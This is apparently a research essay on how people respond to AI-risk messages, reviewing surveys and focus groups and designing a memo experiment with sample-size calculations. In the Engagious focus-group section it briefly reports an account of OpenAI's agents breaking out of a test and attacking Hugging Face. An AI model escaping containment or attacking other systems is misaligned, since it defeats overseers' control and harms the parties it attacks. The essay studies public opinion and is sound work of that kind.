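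Campaigners have studied which AI dangers people respond to most. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best. Those about existential risk did worst overall, although they ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

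Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people defend themselves against reminders of death by playing down, avoiding or rejecting the message, which is close to the idea that dread leads to denial. Their data can't confirm this, because a parent who fully believes that AI could kill everyone might still pick the message about children, either because it concerns her own family or because it suggests something she can do. The method also only ranks messages against each other, so it doesn't show whether any of them raised or lowered belief. In polls the paper cites, around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, which is evidence against widespread denial.

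### Supporting a fix without believing in the danger

In July and August 2026, the research company Engagious held focus groups in which conservative and liberal Americans turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. The policies included government safety tests, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for emergencies.

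So people can welcome a fix without accepting the worst danger it is meant to prevent. They may have wanted the policies for other reasons, since the same messages also covered jobs, privacy and harm to children. Similarly, an executive might approve the monitoring program because it would catch ordinary software faults, but still think a serious accident is very unlikely.

In the first round of groups, Engagious tried to make a catastrophe believable by quoting warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. This worked fairly well with liberals but not with conservatives. Before the second round, it replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

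If this is right, evidence changed people's views when a list of acceptable policies had not. But Engagious gives no figures for the change and didn't randomly assign people to the two scripts. The scripts also differed in other ways. For example, the second acknowledged that the dangers sounded like science fiction.

Some of the comments also fit solution aversion. Conservatives grudgingly accepted particular rules but distrusted the idea of "more regulation", and some of the men worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement, so they seem to have objected to a fix that would bind only one side, as an executive might object to slowing down alone.

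### How much a good argument can change beliefs

Some people change their estimates after hearing the case for AI risk. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after the event, which consisted of a short talk, a longer conversation in which Kestin raised counterarguments, and audience questions. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys.

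The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because people chose from wide ranges and the median moved from "40–60%" to "60–80%".

People who had heard little about the subject moved most, by 12 points on average, and none of them moved down. Those who had heard a great deal moved by 3 points. None of the ten self-described experts gave a higher figure afterwards, and two gave a lower one. Ten people are too few to show much about experts, but the trend across the whole audience suggests that people who already know the arguments, as most AI executives do, will be harder to persuade. Field's survey of AI experts was too small to settle this, with about 22 people for each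 text.

Without a control group, we can't tell how much of the increase came from the arguments and how much from social pressure or from answering the same question twice. People who choose to attend a talk with that title are also unusually interested in the subject. A pilot described in *Effective AI Outreach* also had no control group. In it, 79% of participants said they had become more concerned after about three minutes of material on catastrophic risks, but people who have just read a warning may say so out of politeness.

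Kestin and Soares's question is a good model, though. They asked people to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", so the question came close to measuring conditional belief. They adapted it from a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% to a version without that assumption. The gap between 5% and 50% is probably due more to the unusual audience than to the wording, but researchers could easily measure the effect of the wording by including the assumption for a random half of a sample.

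### Warnings and promises in the same message

People who learn about a risk don't automatically learn what to do about it. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested this with 500 people, using the example of chatbots for health information. One group saw only the usual brief disclaimer. The other four groups saw cards that described the risks either in general or specifically for health, with or without an explanation of why chatbots make such errors.

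The cards reduced trust in chatbots by 0.45 standard deviations, and the health-specific ones reduced it further. But people were no more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Confidence was higher than with the plain disclaimer only among those who already knew more about AI. In the terms of fear-appeal research, the cards made the threat clearer without improving most people's self-efficacy. The experiment didn't vary the advice, so it can't show whether better advice would have made people more willing to believe in the risks.

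A much larger experiment did include remedies, but every message contained one. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in the autumn of 2024. Some read a fictional politician's statement about AI and automation. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers. In the balanced version, the politician called the future uncertain and promised to do both.

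The pessimistic statement raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points. Yet the groups did not differ significantly in how likely they thought they were to lose their own jobs to technology. The promise to protect workers may have offset the effect of the frightening forecast, or people may have believed the forecast about the economy without applying it to themselves. The study could not distinguish these explanations because no group read the forecast without the promise.

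The optimistic and balanced statements also made people about 3 percentage points less willing to sign a petition. The pessimistic statement didn't reduce willingness to sign, even though it too contained a politician's promise to act. The drop therefore looks only a little like moral hazard, in which people relax because a politician has promised to act. By a follow-up survey a couple of months later, the statements no longer had a detectable effect on which policies people wanted.

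### The missing experiment

The missing experiment would resemble the executive's three memos. Participants would all read the same evidence, but each would be randomly assigned a memo that ends there, adds that no fix exists, proposes the monitoring program, or proposes the inspection law.

The version that presents the evidence without a fix is the baseline that Campbell and Kay's climate experiment lacked. The monitoring program and the law should remove the same share of the risk, so that people don't prefer one just because it works better. The law has to be binding as well as costly, because an executive can decline a voluntary fix.

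The researchers should tell readers about the lottery and explain that outside reviewers wrote the endings without seeing the test results, so that readers don't treat the ending as a clue. They should leave out the safety team's 20% estimate, since many readers would just repeat it. They should also check that readers noticed the ending, because when Battiston and colleagues quizzed participants about what they had just read, about four in ten made at least one mistake.

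In the first two questions, participants would estimate the chance of a serious accident within five years, both without the fix and overall. They would also estimate how likely the fix is to be adopted and how much of the risk it would remove. The researchers could then calculate what each person's overall estimate should be. Anyone whose estimate is much lower than that is assuming that something besides the fix will reduce the risk.

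To measure acknowledgement, the researchers would invite people to sign a public statement that the danger is real. Unlike ControlAI's statement, this one should not mention a remedy. The researchers should record who actually signs, since almost 43% of Battiston and colleagues' participants said they would sign a petition but only about 3% signed it on the website.

The table shows what different explanations predict.

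| If this is true | Conditional belief | Signing the statement |
|---|---|---|
| People judge the danger by the evidence alone | The same in all four groups | Depends on their other reasons for speaking |
| People deny dangers that have no fix | Lower when they read that no fix exists than when the memo mentions none | Lower in the same group |
| People deny dangers when they dislike the fix | Lower with the law than when the memo mentions no fix | Lower in the same group |
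| A fix only makes it easier to speak | The same in all four groups | Highest with the monitoring program |

The best result for the safety team would be higher conditional belief with the monitoring program than with no mention of a fix. That would mean that offering an easy fix increases belief, rather than just avoiding the harm that a disliked fix does.

### How many people it would take

The number of people depends on how much their answers vary and how small an effect the researchers want to detect. For the usual standards, which are a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the formula is roughly

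people per group = 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

When Dreksler and colleagues asked for answers on a scale from 0 to 100, the standard deviations were mostly between 27 and 36 points. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 490 people per group, or nearly 2,000 across all four groups, if the standard deviation is 28, and about 770 per group if it is 35.

A study could reasonably aim to detect a 5-point difference. In Kahan and colleagues' climate experiment, the remedy shifted sceptics' opinion of the research by 0.17 standard deviations, which equals 4.8 points if the standard deviation is 28 points. Smaller differences quickly become impractical to detect, and a 1-point difference would require about 12,300 people per group.

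They would need more people to find out whether a fix affects one kind of person, or one kind of answer, more than another. To test whether the monitoring program changes what people say in public more than what they say in private, they would need four groups, with and without the program, each answering either under their own names or anonymously. They would then compare the program's effect on public answers with its effect on private ones. This difference is harder to measure than a single effect because chance affects all four averages. If the program raised public answers by 5 points more than private ones, they would need about 980 people in each group, or nearly 4,000 in total, to detect it.

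Researchers can reduce the number of people needed by asking participants beforehand how concerned they are about AI in general and adjusting for their answers. A correlation of 0.7 between these answers and the later ones would cut the number by about half. But making three comparisons between the four groups increases the chance of a false positive. A simple correction for this would raise the number of people needed per group from 490 to about 660.

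### Lawmakers and executives

An online panel can supply 2,000 members of the public, but leaders are much scarcer. The table shows the smallest difference the four-version experiment could reliably detect with as many participants as some earlier surveys of leaders and experts, again assuming a standard deviation of 28. The last row is hypothetical.

| Participants | Total | People per version | Smallest detectable difference |
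|---|---|---|---|
| Danish city councillors, 2014 | 954 | 238 | 7 points |
| US local officials, 2023 | 504 | 126 | 10 points |
| AI researchers, 2024 | 502 | 125 | 10 points |
| AI executives | 100 | 25 | 22 points |

The officials in the second row are the ones Hatz and colleagues surveyed. Even if all 650 members of the British House of Commons took part, the experiment could detect only differences of about 9 points or more.

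A hundred executives would be enough if the effect were as large as in Campbell and Kay's experiment, where the gap between the two remedies was about 0.9 standard deviations, or 25 points. The experiment would probably fail to detect an effect as small as the one Kahan and colleagues found, and a safety team might then wrongly conclude that the fix doesn't matter. The margin of error on each comparison would be about 15 points either way, so the result would be compatible both with no effect and with quite a large one.

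AI researchers are easier to reach, but still hard to recruit. Dreksler and colleagues emailed invitations to 10,550 of them and offered each participant $50. Of the 9,407 people who received the email, 582 responded, a rate of 6.2%. At that rate, recruiting nearly 2,000 participants would take about 32,000 delivered invitations and almost $100,000 in payments. Most of those participants would not work on the most capable models. Dreksler and colleagues suggest that future studies look specifically at researchers who do.

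The people most likely to avoid bad news may not take part. Dreksler and colleagues handled this well by sending invitations that mentioned AI but not the survey's subject. The researchers should also count how many people quit after each ending. If more people quit after reading that no fix exists, they may be avoiding information, and their absence would bias the comparison among those who finish.

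When participants are few, researchers should compare fewer versions. If all 954 Danish councillors had read one of two versions, the experiment could have detected a difference of 5 points. For lawmakers, the most useful comparison is probably between a version that mentions no fix and one that offers the binding law, because their job is to pass laws. A study of executives might instead compare the monitoring program with the statement that no fix exists. That would show whether the fix matters, but not whether the program raised belief in the risk or the statement lowered it.

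Another option is for each person to read four memos about different AI dangers, each with a different ending. Comparing each person's own answers removes much of the variation between cautious and relaxed people. If a person's answers to different memos had a correlation of 0.5 after allowing for the differences between the dangers, a study of 100 executives could detect an effect as small as about 8 points, rather than 22. But some executives would notice that only the endings followed a pattern, and might try to look consistent.

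The memo's four endings can't all be true of the same danger, so researchers would have to deceive people or tell them that the memo is fictional. Deceiving lawmakers about a public danger would be hard to justify, and could make them less willing to trust researchers who later warn them of a real one. Labeling the memo as fictional avoids this, but executives would then have little reason to fear the danger and no real law to worry about, so the study might underestimate how common denial is.

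An AI company could test this with its real memos, without deceiving anyone. Each executive would estimate how likely an accident is if nobody does anything further, either just before or just after reading the page about the fix, with the order chosen at random. If ten executives did this for 30 memos each, the company would have 300 estimates. Some executives always give higher figures than others, and some memos describe worse dangers. If adjusting for these differences reduced the standard deviation from 28 percentage points to 15, the company could detect an average shift of about 5 points. The estimates would have to stay anonymous, or the executives might write down whatever would look best if the memo later came up in court.
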